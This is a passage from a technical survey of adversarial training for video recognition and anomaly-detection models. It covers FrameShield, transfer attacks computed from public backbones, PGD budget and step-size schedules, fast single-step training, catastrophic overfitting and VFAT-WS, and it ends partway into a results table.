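Adversarial training of the ordinary network accounts for nearly all of the improvement. OUDefend adds an average of 1.5 percentage points, mostly from the border attack. On the other five attacks, the average gain is 0.4 points. Under dense PGD, the gain is about one clip in 400, which could easily come from a different random start. Adding layers can even make results worse, as happened with the denoising blocks. A version of OUDefend with only the shrinking branch had 33.2% accuracy under dense PGD, slightly below the network with no added block.

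Each figure for adversarial training comes from a separate model trained on the attack in that column. Lo and Patel's multi-attack defence instead uses one model with separate normalisation layers for each attack type. Lo and colleagues report 77.9% clean accuracy for a version of OUDefend trained on clean videos, so this figure doesn't show how much accuracy the robust versions lose on unaltered clips. Wang and colleagues later used OUDefend as a baseline and report a shorter training time for their own method.

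### FrameShield: frozen features and a maximum over time

Even with a trainable backbone, the gradient may not reach every part of the video. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in video anomaly detection, where a model has to find the frames of a surveillance video that show something unusual, such as a fight or an accident. Labelling every frame takes a lot of work, so each training video usually has only one label, normal or abnormal. The model gives every frame an anomaly score, takes the highest as the video's score, and compares it with the label.

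The maximum blocks most of the gradient. If f(x_i) is the score of frame i, then

$$\nabla_X\, \ell\Big(\max_i f(x_i),\, y\Big) = \ell' \cdot \nabla_X f(x_j), \qquad j = \arg\max_i f(x_i)$$

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the video's score. Only frame j, the one with the highest score, contributes.

A normal video might have three frames that score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. To cause a false alarm, the attack raises the highest score. That frame still has the highest score at the next step, so the attack never changes the other two. The model learns to resist a change to one frame, but a real attacker can raise the scores of all three. In an abnormal video, the attack lowers the highest score until another frame scores higher, then switches to that frame, but it still leaves frames with low scores unchanged.

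Nafez and colleagues compared attacks through the maximum frame score with attacks on the individual frame scores, using a model without adversarial training. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal frame gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and a value near zero means that the attack has reversed the ranking. With a budget of 2/255, attacks through the maximum left AUROC within abnormal videos at 45% to 51% on three datasets, while attacks on the individual frame scores reduced it to 0.6% or less. Replacing the maximum with smoother functions, which let some gradient through to every frame, did not make the first kind of attack as strong as the second.

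FrameShield avoids the maximum by giving every part of the video its own label. It starts from X-CLIP, a pretrained model that relates videos to text, and works with chunks of 16 frames. Training has two phases:

1. The model trains on clean videos with the usual maximum. It then labels each chunk of the abnormal training videos as normal or abnormal, depending on whether the chunk's score exceeds 0.5. These guesses are the pseudo-labels. Chunks from normal videos need no guess, since all of them are normal.
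2. The program computes a separate loss for each chunk and adds the losses up. A ten-step PGD attack raises this sum, so it perturbs the whole video, and training updates the video encoder as well.

Wrong pseudo-labels do more damage in adversarial training than in ordinary training. If phase one labels a fight as normal, the attack makes the chunk look even more abnormal, and the model is then trained to classify it as normal. Nafez and colleagues therefore added synthetic anomalies with exact labels. To make one, they take a run of frames from a normal video, heavily distort a prominent region and move the distorted patch along a curved path from frame to frame.

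The next table shows how AUROC over all test videos changes on TAD (traffic videos) and MSAD (surveillance scenes) as these changes are made to the same basic network. The attack is PGD with 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.5/255.

| Training | TAD, clean | TAD, attacked | MSAD, clean | MSAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 90.3% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 0.2% |
| Attack through the maximum | 86.2% | 26.1% | 79.1% | 26.6% |
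| Attack on chunks with pseudo-labels | 88.2% | 73.2% | 80.6% | 64.2% |
| Pseudo-labels and synthetic anomalies | 85.1% | 77.2% | 78.9% | 76.2% |

Most of the gain comes from replacing the maximum with chunk labels. Nafez and colleagues call training through the maximum ineffective, which is slightly too harsh, since it raises the result from almost nothing to about 26%. That is still well below what guessing would achieve, so an attacker can make normal frames look more suspicious than abnormal ones.

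They also trained four earlier methods adversarially with the same protocol. The second column shows the obstacle that they identified in each.

| Method | Obstacle | ShanghaiTech, clean | ShanghaiTech, attacked | TAD, clean | TAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM | frozen features | 88.7% | 17.3% | 83.4% | 16.0% |
| VAD-CLIP | frozen features | 93.1% | 15.4% | 88.4% | 14.2% |
| Base MIL | maximum over time | 89.0% | 17.2% | 82.9% | 14.3% |
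| UMIL | maximum over time | 91.4% | 18.3% | 87.8% | 19.7% |
| FrameShield | none | 89.5% | 87.1% | 85.1% | 77.2% |

UMIL fine-tunes its backbone but did hardly better than the methods with frozen features, so unfreezing the backbone isn't enough if the loss passes through a maximum. The comparison doesn't include a model with chunk labels and a frozen backbone, so it can't show how much of the weakness of RTFM and VAD-CLIP comes from freezing alone.

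FrameShield also scores higher over all videos than within the abnormal ones, where the model has to find when the anomaly occurs. On TAD its AUROC within abnormal videos is 50.9% without an attack, no better than guessing, and 30.0% under attack. On MSAD the figures are 64.4% and 60.2%. The overall score benefits from the many normal videos, which the model can recognise as normal throughout. The attack budget is also small, a sixteenth of the 8/255 common for action classifiers. Within that budget, the protection holds up reasonably well against two stronger attack methods, which lowered the overall AUROC on MSAD from 76.2% to 74.7% and 73.6%.

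### Pretrained weights or a fresh start

Training the whole model can start from pretrained weights. DeepSAVA's I3D starts from Kinetics weights, its CNN-LSTM uses an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and FrameShield starts from X-CLIP. Pretrained weights are used mainly because datasets such as UCF-101 are small. The version of ShanghaiTech that Nafez and colleagues used has only 238 training videos, far too few to teach a large network what people and vehicles look like. With pretrained weights, FrameShield's adversarial phase took about 30 hours on two RTX 4090 graphics cards.

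A model built on a pretrained backbone inherits the backbone's weaknesses, but further training can reduce them. When Nafez and colleagues trained FrameShield on clean videos only, its AUROC on ShanghaiTech was 97.4% without an attack and 5.4% with one. With adversarial training, these figures were 89.5% and 87.1%. They didn't train the same network from random weights, so it is unclear whether that would make the final model more robust. It would take more data and more computation, since every additional epoch includes the attack steps. As a compromise, the CNN-LSTM recipe in the DeepSAVA repository adversarially trains the backbone before using it to extract features.

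### Attacks computed from a public backbone

Public pretrained weights carry another risk, because an attacker can download them too. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, attacked video models using only the public backbone the models were built on. The attacker doesn't know the final task, has no access to its training data or labels, and never queries the finished model.

Without labels, the attack can't raise a classification loss. Instead it looks for a perturbation that moves the backbone's features as far as possible from their original values:

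$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\lVert g_\varphi(X+\delta) - g_\varphi(X) \big\rVert_1$$

Lu and colleagues add two further terms. The first compares the features of each clean frame with those of the altered frames, and vice versa, to push the altered features away in a direction that also works on other models. The second makes the features of neighbouring altered frames less alike, which disrupts the continuity that video models use.

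They computed the perturbations on VideoMAE-base, a public video transformer, with a budget of 8/255 and only four steps. They then used them to attack four systems for temporal action detection, the task of finding which actions occur in a long video and when. Three use features from a frozen backbone, and the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes VideoMAE. The scores below are mean average precision on THUMOS14, a standard dataset for the task. This measure ranges from 0 to 100% and is higher when both the labels and the timing are right.

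| System | Backbone | No attack | Basic feature attack | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | frozen | 50.40% | 7.59% | 0.79% |
| TriDet | frozen | 49.85% | 6.94% | 0.40% |
| DyFADet | frozen | 49.85% | 8.29% | 0.45% |
| AdaTAD | fine-tuned | 53.17% | 21.08% | 3.05% |

Fine-tuning helped against the basic attack but made no meaningful difference against the strongest one. On Charades, a dataset of everyday activities at home, AdaTAD fell from 36.05% to 5.71%. Each test used 100 random videos, enough to establish drops this large.

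Lu and colleagues explain the difference with the chain rule. The gradient of a network with m blocks is a product of the gradients of its blocks. If fine-tuning adds a change h_i to block f_i, the attacker's gradient is off by

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}\big(\nabla f_i + \nabla h_i\big) - \prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f_i$$

When the backbone is frozen at its public weights, every h_i is zero and the attacker can compute the path from pixels to features exactly, so only the head is unknown. Fine-tuning the backbone introduces an error into that computation, which is small if the weights stay close to the public version. AdaTAD uses parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves most of the network unchanged.

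None of the four systems was adversarially trained, so the results don't show that the attack would defeat a model like FrameShield. Adversarially training the whole backbone should help, because it makes the features less sensitive to small changes and moves the weights away from the public copy. Adversarially training only the head leaves the attacker with an exact copy of the backbone. Developers who start from a public checkpoint can measure the remaining risk by computing perturbations on that checkpoint and testing them on the finished model, in addition to running the usual white-box tests.

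## Setting the strength of the training attack

The strength of a PGD attack depends on the budget ε, the step size α and the number of steps M. If the attack is too weak, the model learns little from it, and if it is too strong, the model may not learn to recognise the actions at all. Kinfu and Vidal have examined these settings for video in the most detail. They trained 3D ResNeXt-101, a 3D convolutional network, first on Kinetics-700, a collection of more than 650,000 videos, and then on UCF-101. All values of ε and α below are in units of 1/255.

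### How the three settings interact

An attack that starts from the unaltered clip can change a colour value by at most M × α. With ε = 8 and α = 0.5, ten steps can change a value by at most 5, so the attack cannot use its whole budget. Steps can also be too large. If α is 2ε or more, each step takes the change in a value to or past one end of the budget, and the projection sets it to exactly +ε or −ε. Only these two changes are then possible, so increasing α further has no effect.

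Kinfu and Vidal attacked a model trained on clean videos with many combinations of α and M and plotted the resulting loss as a surface. The surface has a narrow ridge. Below a certain step size the attack was very weak, above the best value it weakened again, and from α = 2ε the surface was flat, as the projection makes inevitable. The best step size was about 1 for ε = 4 and about 1.8 for ε = 8. They repeated the search for budgets between 1 and 12 and fitted a line to the results:

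$$\hat\alpha \approx 0.2\,(\epsilon + 1)$$

For ε = 4 this gives 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, for ε = 8 it gives 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and for ε = 12 it gives 2.6. Dividing the budget by the step size shows what the rule means in practice:

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\hat\alpha} \approx \frac{5\epsilon}{\epsilon+1} < 5$$

For any budget, five steps are enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, and ten are enough to cross from one edge to the other. The settings Mądry and colleagues used for images (ε = 8, α = 2, seven steps) are close to this. The line comes from one network and one dataset, so it is only a first guess for other models.

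After ten epochs of adversarial training at ε = 8, the model was more robust and the highest loss was much lower. A wider range of step sizes came close to that loss, but the best step size was the same as before. Training with a fixed budget can therefore keep the same step size α throughout.

### What each strength produced

Kinfu and Vidal then trained five models against PGD and tested each at four budgets, always with the step size that maximizes the loss. The figures are accuracies on the UCF-101 test videos.

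| Training attack | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% | 1.89% |
| ε = 8, α = 1.8 (loss-maximising) | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.39% |
| ε = 8, α = 0.9 (half of that) | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.22% |
| ε = 8, α = 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| ε = 4, α = 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
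| ε = 12, α = 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |

Clean accuracy falls as the training budget rises. In the three runs with α = ε, it was 70.1% at ε = 4, 64.1% at ε = 8 and 34.3% at ε = 12. If an attacker altered some of the videos with ε = 8 and left the rest alone, the undefended model would classify more videos correctly than the model trained at ε = 8 until the altered share passed 57%. This comparison counts all errors equally, but a platform may care more about one banned video that gets through than about several ordinary mistakes.

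The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network, 3D ResNet-18, at ε = 8. Its clean accuracy fell from 51.1% to 42.5% on UCF-101 and from 37.9% to 15.7% on HMDB-51, which has about half as many clips. A video transformer lost more, falling from 59.9% to 40.2% on UCF-101 and from 49.6% to 18.5% on HMDB-51.

Other details of the training can matter as much as the budget. Lo and Patel also trained 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF-101 with ε = 4, using five PGD steps, and got 78.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% under attack. The corresponding figures in the table are 70.1% and 40.5%. A weaker test attack might explain the difference in accuracy under attack, but not the difference in clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack. The two teams used different training recipes, and the resulting 8.5-point gap in clean accuracy is larger than many of the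 differences between the rows above.

### Why the loss-maximising attack did so badly

The model trained with the step size that maximised the loss did worst on clean videos and worse than the α = 8 model at every budget, even though the min-max formulation is defined by the perturbation with the highest loss. Kinfu and Vidal conclude that optimal attacks do not produce a strong defence.

A simpler explanation, given the clean accuracy of 28.8%, is that this training run largely failed to learn the task. A model that gets so few unaltered videos right cannot have high accuracy under attack. At ε = 8 it kept 48% of its correct answers (13.9 out of 28.8), compared with 36% for the model trained with α = 8 and 27% for the one trained with α = 0.9. This ratio makes a weak model look more robust than it is, because the few videos it gets right are probably the easiest ones. Still, the model did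 learn to resist perturbations, and its main problem was recognising the actions.

A loss-maximising step size doesn't always have this effect. In *MultAV*, Lo and Patel (2020) trained 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101 with ε = 4, five steps and α = 1, the step size that the fitted rule gives. They tested the model against an attack that multiplies or divides each colour value by up to 1.04, so a value of 100 can rise by 4 and a value of 200 by 8. Accuracy under this attack was 41.6%, against 7.2% for the undefended network. This test differs from PGD, but a model that had failed to learn the actions could not have reached 41.6%. Kinfu and Vidal's table has a loss-maximising run only at ε = 8, where the attack is stronger.

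Research on images suggests why such failures happen. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, point out that PGD keeps raising the loss after the model has given a wrong label. By the last steps, the altered images of one class can lie deep among the images of another, at least in the network's features. The altered images of different classes then overlap, and the model can't find a boundary between them.

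Their remedy is to stop the attack early. Once the model mislabels an example, PGD takes only τ more steps, with τ between 0 and 3. In their tests on CIFAR-10, raising τ beyond 2 kept lowering clean accuracy but hardly improved robust accuracy. Ordinary PGD training worked at the usual budget of 8 and failed above roughly 15. So maximizing the loss can work, but it can harm training when the attack is too strong for what the model can learn at that point.

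The run with α = 0.9 may have worked better because its attack was weaker than the nominal budget of ε = 8 would allow. With that step size, an attack starting from the clean clip needs nine steps to reach ε = 8. Kinfu and Vidal do not report how many steps they used in training, but five, for example, would take the attack no further than 4.5. A weaker attack would also explain why the results are within three points of those for ε = 4 and α = 4 in every column.

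Each setting also has only one reported result. Several runs per setting would show whether the loss-maximising step size reliably fails at ε = 8 or this run failed for another reason, such as an unsuitable learning rate.

### Smaller, matched or larger budgets

Kinfu and Vidal also claim that training with a smaller budget than the test budget gives more robustness, but their table mostly contradicts this. Among the three models trained with α = ε, the one trained at ε = 8 had the highest accuracy when tested at ε = 8, with 23.3% compared with 19.9% for the ε = 4 model and 17.8% for the ε = 12 model. At a test budget of 4, the model trained at ε = 4 led by 0.6 points, or about 23 of the 3,783 test videos, which is too few to mean much.

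A smaller training budget did better only in the test at ε = 12, by 0.1 points, or four videos. The matched model there had 34.3% clean accuracy, so it too had partly failed to learn the task. At ε = 15, beyond all the training budgets, the model trained with the largest budget did best. Elsewhere in the paper, Kinfu and Vidal write that a model trained at a given budget almost always beats the others at that budget, which describes their data better.

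Zhang and colleagues argue instead for a training budget larger than the one expected in an attack. Using early stopping, they raised the training budget of a large CIFAR-10 network from 8 to 16. Its accuracy under the same 20-step attack rose from 46.1% to 49.9%, while its clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 87.0%. A larger budget can therefore help if the model can learn from it, which is a reason to increase the budget gradually.

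### Changing the budget during training

Kinfu and Vidal tried two ways of varying the budget, along with a generative network that cleans videos before classification. Their adaptive adversarial training (Adaptive AT) draws a budget at random for each batch from the set 0, 2, 4, …, 12. The probability of drawing budget ε_i depends on how badly the model currently does against it:

$$P(\epsilon_i) = \frac{\sum_{n} L\big(F_\theta(X_n+\delta_n^{i}),\, y_n\big)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{n} L\big(F_\theta(X_n+\delta_n^{j}),\, y_n\big)}$$

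Here δ_n^i is the attack on clip n with budget ε_i. Suppose there were only three budgets, 0, 4 and 8, with average losses of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0. The program would draw them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Larger budgets normally cause higher losses, so the program draws strong attacks more often, but it still draws some clean clips (ε = 0). Updating the probabilities requires attacking the training clips at every budget, so Kinfu and Vidal updated them only every ten epochs. The same scheme can draw attack types instead of budgets.

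Their curriculum adversarial training (Curriculum AT) changes the attack budget in a fixed order during training. One version raises it from 0 to 12, and the other lowers it from 12 to 0. An earlier curriculum for images raised the number of PGD steps and left the budget unchanged.

The next table compares these methods with two of the fixed budgets, all with α = ε. The last column is a rough average of accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 8, calculated by interpolating linearly between the results at 0, 4 and 8. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) proposed this kind of average, called "expected robustness", because a deployed model receives both altered and unaltered inputs.

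| Training budget | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 | Average, 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Fixed at 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| Adaptive, 0 to 12 | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% | 39.2% |
| Falling, 12 to 0 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.61% | 5.40% | 27.0% |
| Rising, 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% | 43.7% |

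The rising curriculum gave the best result under every attack, but its clean accuracy was three points lower than with a fixed budget of 8. Since the curriculum ends at ε = 12, the closer comparison is with the model trained at a fixed budget of 12, which it beat by 26.8 points on clean videos and 11.4 points at ε = 8. The network could evidently learn from attacks at ε = 12, provided that training didn't start with them.

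The rising curriculum helps mainly against strong attacks. Averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 8, a fixed training budget of 4 reaches 42.8%, only a point below the curriculum. If most videos are expected to be clean or faintly perturbed, the small fixed budget works about as well and is simpler to run.

### Why the order matters

The rising and falling curricula cover the same range of budgets, but accuracy at ε = 8 is 29.2% with the rising curriculum and 11.5% with the falling one. One likely reason is that the falling curriculum ends with nearly clean videos, so training no longer reinforces the robustness the model learned earlier. Ending with nearly clean videos should produce high clean accuracy, but the model reached only 47.8%, 13.3 points below the rising version. The strong attacks at the beginning seem to have harmed the model in ways that later epochs did not reverse.

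Ngnawé and colleagues observed this kind of damage in image models. They started from ordinary pretrained weights and adversarially trained six networks on five datasets for 50 epochs. Without an attack, accuracy on the new task began to rise in the first epoch. With a fixed budget of 4, one network did not begin to improve until about epoch 10 on general objects, about epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft variants. The longer the delay, the more clean accuracy the network had lost by the end of training. They attribute the delay to the attack distorting the pretrained features before the network has adapted them to the new task.

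They therefore set the budget in epoch t to a fraction of the target budget ε_g:

$$\epsilon(t) = \epsilon_g \cdot \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[2pt] 1 & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network trains on clean images for the first quarter of the run, the budget grows steadily over the next half, and training continues at the full budget for the last quarter. In classifying car models with a target of 8, a Swin transformer trained on this schedule reached 78.0% clean accuracy and 23.5% robust accuracy, compared with 13.2% and 5.6% under a fixed budget. At that target, the schedule gave higher clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset and higher robust accuracy in 28. At a target of 4, where fixed training fails less often, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30.

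When they varied the schedule by switching directly from clean images to the full budget, accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover unless the clean phase was short. Drawing a random budget in each epoch also often failed, because strong attacks could come early. Adaptive AT can also use strong attacks early, which may be why it did worse than the rising curriculum in every column of the table. Increasing the budget linearly over the whole run, the variation most like Kinfu and Vidal's rising curriculum, performed almost as well as the full schedule.

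Schedules help less when the pretrained weights are already robust. Ngnawé and colleagues found that in this case a schedule still raised clean accuracy but usually lowered robust accuracy at the target budget. Zhang and colleagues increase the attack's strength gradually without a schedule, by stopping PGD soon after it fools the model. As the model becomes harder to fool, PGD needs more steps, so the training examples become harder too.

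For video, the evidence beyond Kinfu and Vidal's own experiments is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared Kinfu and Vidal's method, which they describe as a combination of the adaptive and curriculum approaches, with plain PGD training. They trained the models at ε = 8 and then attacked them with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks. The table gives the results at ε = 16.

| Dataset and model | Clean, plain PGD | Clean, adaptive | Attacked, plain PGD | Attacked, adaptive |
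|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, 3D ResNet-18 | 42.53% | 41.10% | 24.51% | 26.15% |
| UCF-101, 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 40.00% | 40.55% | 16.70% | 21.65% |
| UCF-101, Video Swin Transformer | 40.22% | 42.42% | 22.09% | 20.55% |
| HMDB-51, 3D ResNet-18 | 15.72% | 18.08% | 10.63% | 11.64% |
| HMDB-51, 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 15.42% | 15.20% | 11.44% | 10.55% |
| HMDB-51, Video Swin Transformer | 18.52% | 22.73% | 11.00% | 10.48% |

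Robust accuracy rose in three cases and fell in three, and only one change was larger than two points. Training took 10% to 28% longer. Wang and colleagues also ran a PGD test, but the AutoAttack results are more reliable because several models scored higher under PGD than on clean videos, and an effective attack should lower accuracy. Their undefended networks had much lower clean accuracy than Kinfu and Vidal's (51.1% compared with 92.3% for 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101). If the schedule works mainly by protecting good pretrained features, a network that starts with weaker features would benefit less.

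### Overfitting to the training attacks

In Kinfu and Vidal's run with the rising curriculum, the gap between accuracy on the training videos and accuracy on the validation videos kept widening. The model was learning to handle attacks on the clips it trained on faster than attacks on new ones.

They take this as a sign that stronger attacks lead to more overfitting. The plot alone doesn't show this, because the budget and the number of iterations rise together, and a model tends to overfit more the longer it trains on the same clips. A run of the same length with a constant budget would separate the two effects. The small dataset probably contributes too, especially since many UCF-101 clips come from the same videos. But Ngnawé and colleagues found almost no overfitting in their 50-epoch runs on images and used the final weights.

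A model can also overfit to the strength of its training attack. The model trained at a fixed ε = 8 had 23.3% accuracy at that budget but 13.6% at ε = 12, where the model trained with the rising curriculum reached 21.0%. Training with a wider range of budgets reduces this kind of overfitting but doesn't close the gap between training clips and new ones.

### A procedure for choosing the settings

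No study has compared all these choices on video with repeated runs, so the following procedure combines the video results with the more thorough image experiments.

1. Choose the target budget from the threat, and decide how much clean accuracy you can afford to lose. Train a model without attacks for comparison.
2. Attack that model on a few hundred validation clips, starting with α = 0.2(ε + 1) and then trying half and double that value. Use at least five steps, and more for the smaller value, so that M × α is no less than ε. Keep the step size with the highest loss for all later tests.
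3. Start adversarial training with clean clips until validation accuracy levels off, then raise the budget in a straight line and hold it at the target. In a 40-epoch run with a target of 8, this could mean ten clean epochs, twenty in which ε grows by 0.4 each time, and ten at ε = 8. The clean epochs also save computation, since they need no attack.
4. Adjust α as ε grows. Try both the fitted rule and α = ε, because Kinfu and Vidal's best model used α = ε and nobody has tested the fitted rule together with a rising budget on video.
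5. Every few epochs, measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy on validation clips from videos that are not in the training set. Always attack at the target budget, because accuracy at the current training budget can fall simply because the budget has risen. Save the weights with the best robust accuracy among those that meet the clean-accuracy limit.
6. If clean accuracy collapses, lengthen the clean phase or raise the budget more slowly before settling for a smaller target. If training is stable, try a final budget about one and a half times the target, since the curriculum that rose to 12 gave the best accuracy at 8.
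7. Repeat the best two or three settings with different random seeds, and treat differences of a point or two as ties.

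## Reducing the cost of training

Each step of a PGD attack adds a forward and a backward pass, so training against a K-step attack takes about K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. That is about six times for the five-step attacks that Lo and Patel used, and twice for a single-step attack. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed seven-step and single-step training on CIFAR-10. An epoch took 104.9 seconds with seven steps and 25.4 seconds with one, a ratio of 4.1, close to the ratio of 4 expected from the number of passes.

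The saving over a whole run was smaller because single-step training needed more epochs. It took 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, while seven-step training took 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes. Both runs used two techniques that speed up any training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs, and mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with numbers stored in fewer bits. Without them, Mądry and colleagues' original code would have taken about 83 hours on the same hardware, though with a different network. Neither technique changes the attack, so both are a sensible first step for video too.

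### Single-step training from a random start

Where the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) starts from the unaltered input, Wong and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget:

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad \delta = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(F_\theta(X+\delta_0), y)\big)\Big)$$

The recommended step size is α = 1.25ε, which is 10 for a budget of 8 (in units of 1/255). When the gradient at a colour value is positive and the random start is −2 or higher, the step reaches or passes +8, and the projection sets the change to +8. If the start is between −8 and −2, the change ends between +2 and +8. About five-eighths of the values finish at the edge of the budget, and the others finish inside it.

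Small changes to this recipe had large effects on CIFAR-10. The "Attacked" column gives accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts, and the last column gives the training time.

| Training attack (ε = 8) | Clean | Attacked | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from zero (FGSM) | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
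| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues say the single-step method is as effective as PGD training. In this table it is 4.6 points less robust, but it may still be worthwhile because it takes less than a fifth of the time.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two models with 0.0% accuracy underwent catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the single-step attack but loses its resistance to multi-step attacks, usually within one epoch. This loss is not visible in the training log, because the model still classifies the training examples correctly.

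Both failed recipes move every value to the edge of the budget. Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples must also cover the inside of the budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller. In the example above, the average falls from 8 to about 6.9. A single step relies on the loss being roughly linear around the input, and that approximation is better over short distances. If this explanation is right, a random start only postpones the problem, and the paper reports that catastrophic overfitting returns at larger budgets.

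Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved an FGSM-trained image network every 100 batches to track the collapse. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the single-step attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so their directions became unrelated. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average to the collapsed weights. Robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this line, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, so it provides almost no gradient to pull the weights back.

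The robust average was a running average of the weights, which many training programs already keep. Its accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. To prevent the collapse, Pan measures robustness on validation images after every epoch and resets the weights to their average if robustness drops too far. This worked in every run of a single-step method that otherwise failed in half its runs on CIFAR-10. It didn't prevent the collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

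In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a model has learned to associate with particular labels. They propose repairing the weights by fine-tuning or partly reinitialising them, and penalising unusually large weights. Their account and Pan's may be compatible, since both place the damage in the weights.

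All of this work is on images, but the same monitoring can be used on video with little extra compute. A ten-step attack on 200 UCF-101 validation clips takes about 2,000 forward-and-backward passes, compared with 19,000 for one epoch of single-step training. The test attack needs all ten steps. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, so a weak test would have made the failure look like an improvement.

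### How VFAT-WS works

Wang and colleagues designed VFAT-WS (video fast adversarial training with weak-to-strong consistency) to make single-step training work on video. Adversarial noise lies mostly in a frame's high frequencies (its edges and fine texture), whereas the low frequencies (its broad shapes and smooth shading) contain most of what a viewer needs to recognise the action. VFAT-WS therefore scrambles the fine detail during training so that the model relies on it less.

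Each training iteration has five stages:

1. The program blurs every frame with a Gaussian filter. The blurred frame is the low-frequency part, X_LF, and the detail that the blur removes is the high-frequency part, X_HF.
2. It shifts the detail by N frames and adds it back to the blurred frames. The result is the weakly altered clip, X_W = X_LF + Shift(X_HF, N).
3. It makes a strongly altered clip, X_S, with a heavier blur and a longer shift. It also mixes in detail from other videos with 3D CutMixUp, an operation that swaps and blends blocks of space and time.
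4. It attacks X_W and X_S separately, with one PGD step from a random start each. This gives two perturbations, δ_W and δ_S.
5. It updates the weights using the true labels and the model's consistency across the different versions.

If a pixel has the value 120 and its blurred value is 112, its detail is +8. Replacing this with the detail at the same position six frames away, say −5, gives a new value of 107. A motionless background hardly changes, because its detail is the same in both frames, but a moving person gets faint outlines from the other frame. Wang and colleagues used a shift of six frames and a blur kernel of size 3, which removes only very fine detail. They report only one value for each setting, although the weak and strong versions should have different ones.

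The loss for the weight update is

$$L_{total} = \lambda\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{JSD}\big(F(X_W+\delta_W),\,F(X_W)\big)}_{\text{weak consistency}} + \mu\,\underbrace{\mathrm{JSD}\big(F(X_S+\delta_S),\,F(X_W)\big)}_{\text{strong consistency}}\Big] + (1-\lambda)\,L_{CE}$$

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on the weakly altered clip, with and without its perturbation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.69 for completely different ones. With the chosen values λ = μ = 0.8, the weights are 0.8 for weak consistency, 0.64 for strong consistency and 0.2 for the labels.

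The classification loss can be much larger than the divergences, which partly offsets the low weight on the labels. For example, a model that guesses evenly among 101 classes has a classification loss of about 4.6. Training still needs the labels, because without them a model could be perfectly consistent by giving every clip the same prediction. The update includes no classification loss for the strongly altered clip, so the model learns from that clip by matching its prediction to the one for the weakly altered clip, which is easier.

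A simpler variant, VFAT-S, combines the strong alterations with a single-step attack and leaves out the weak-to-strong comparison.

### Accuracy and training time

Wang and colleagues trained three networks on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 for 40 epochs, with frames of 112×112 pixels and a budget of 8. They compared their methods with plain PGD training, Lo and colleagues' OUDefend and Kinfu and Vidal's adaptive method. The tables below leave out the adaptive method, whose results appear in the previous section. Wang and colleagues tested the networks with AutoAttack at budgets of 10 and 16, both above the training budget, and they give no results at 8.

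**UCF-101**

| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 10 | ε = 16 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
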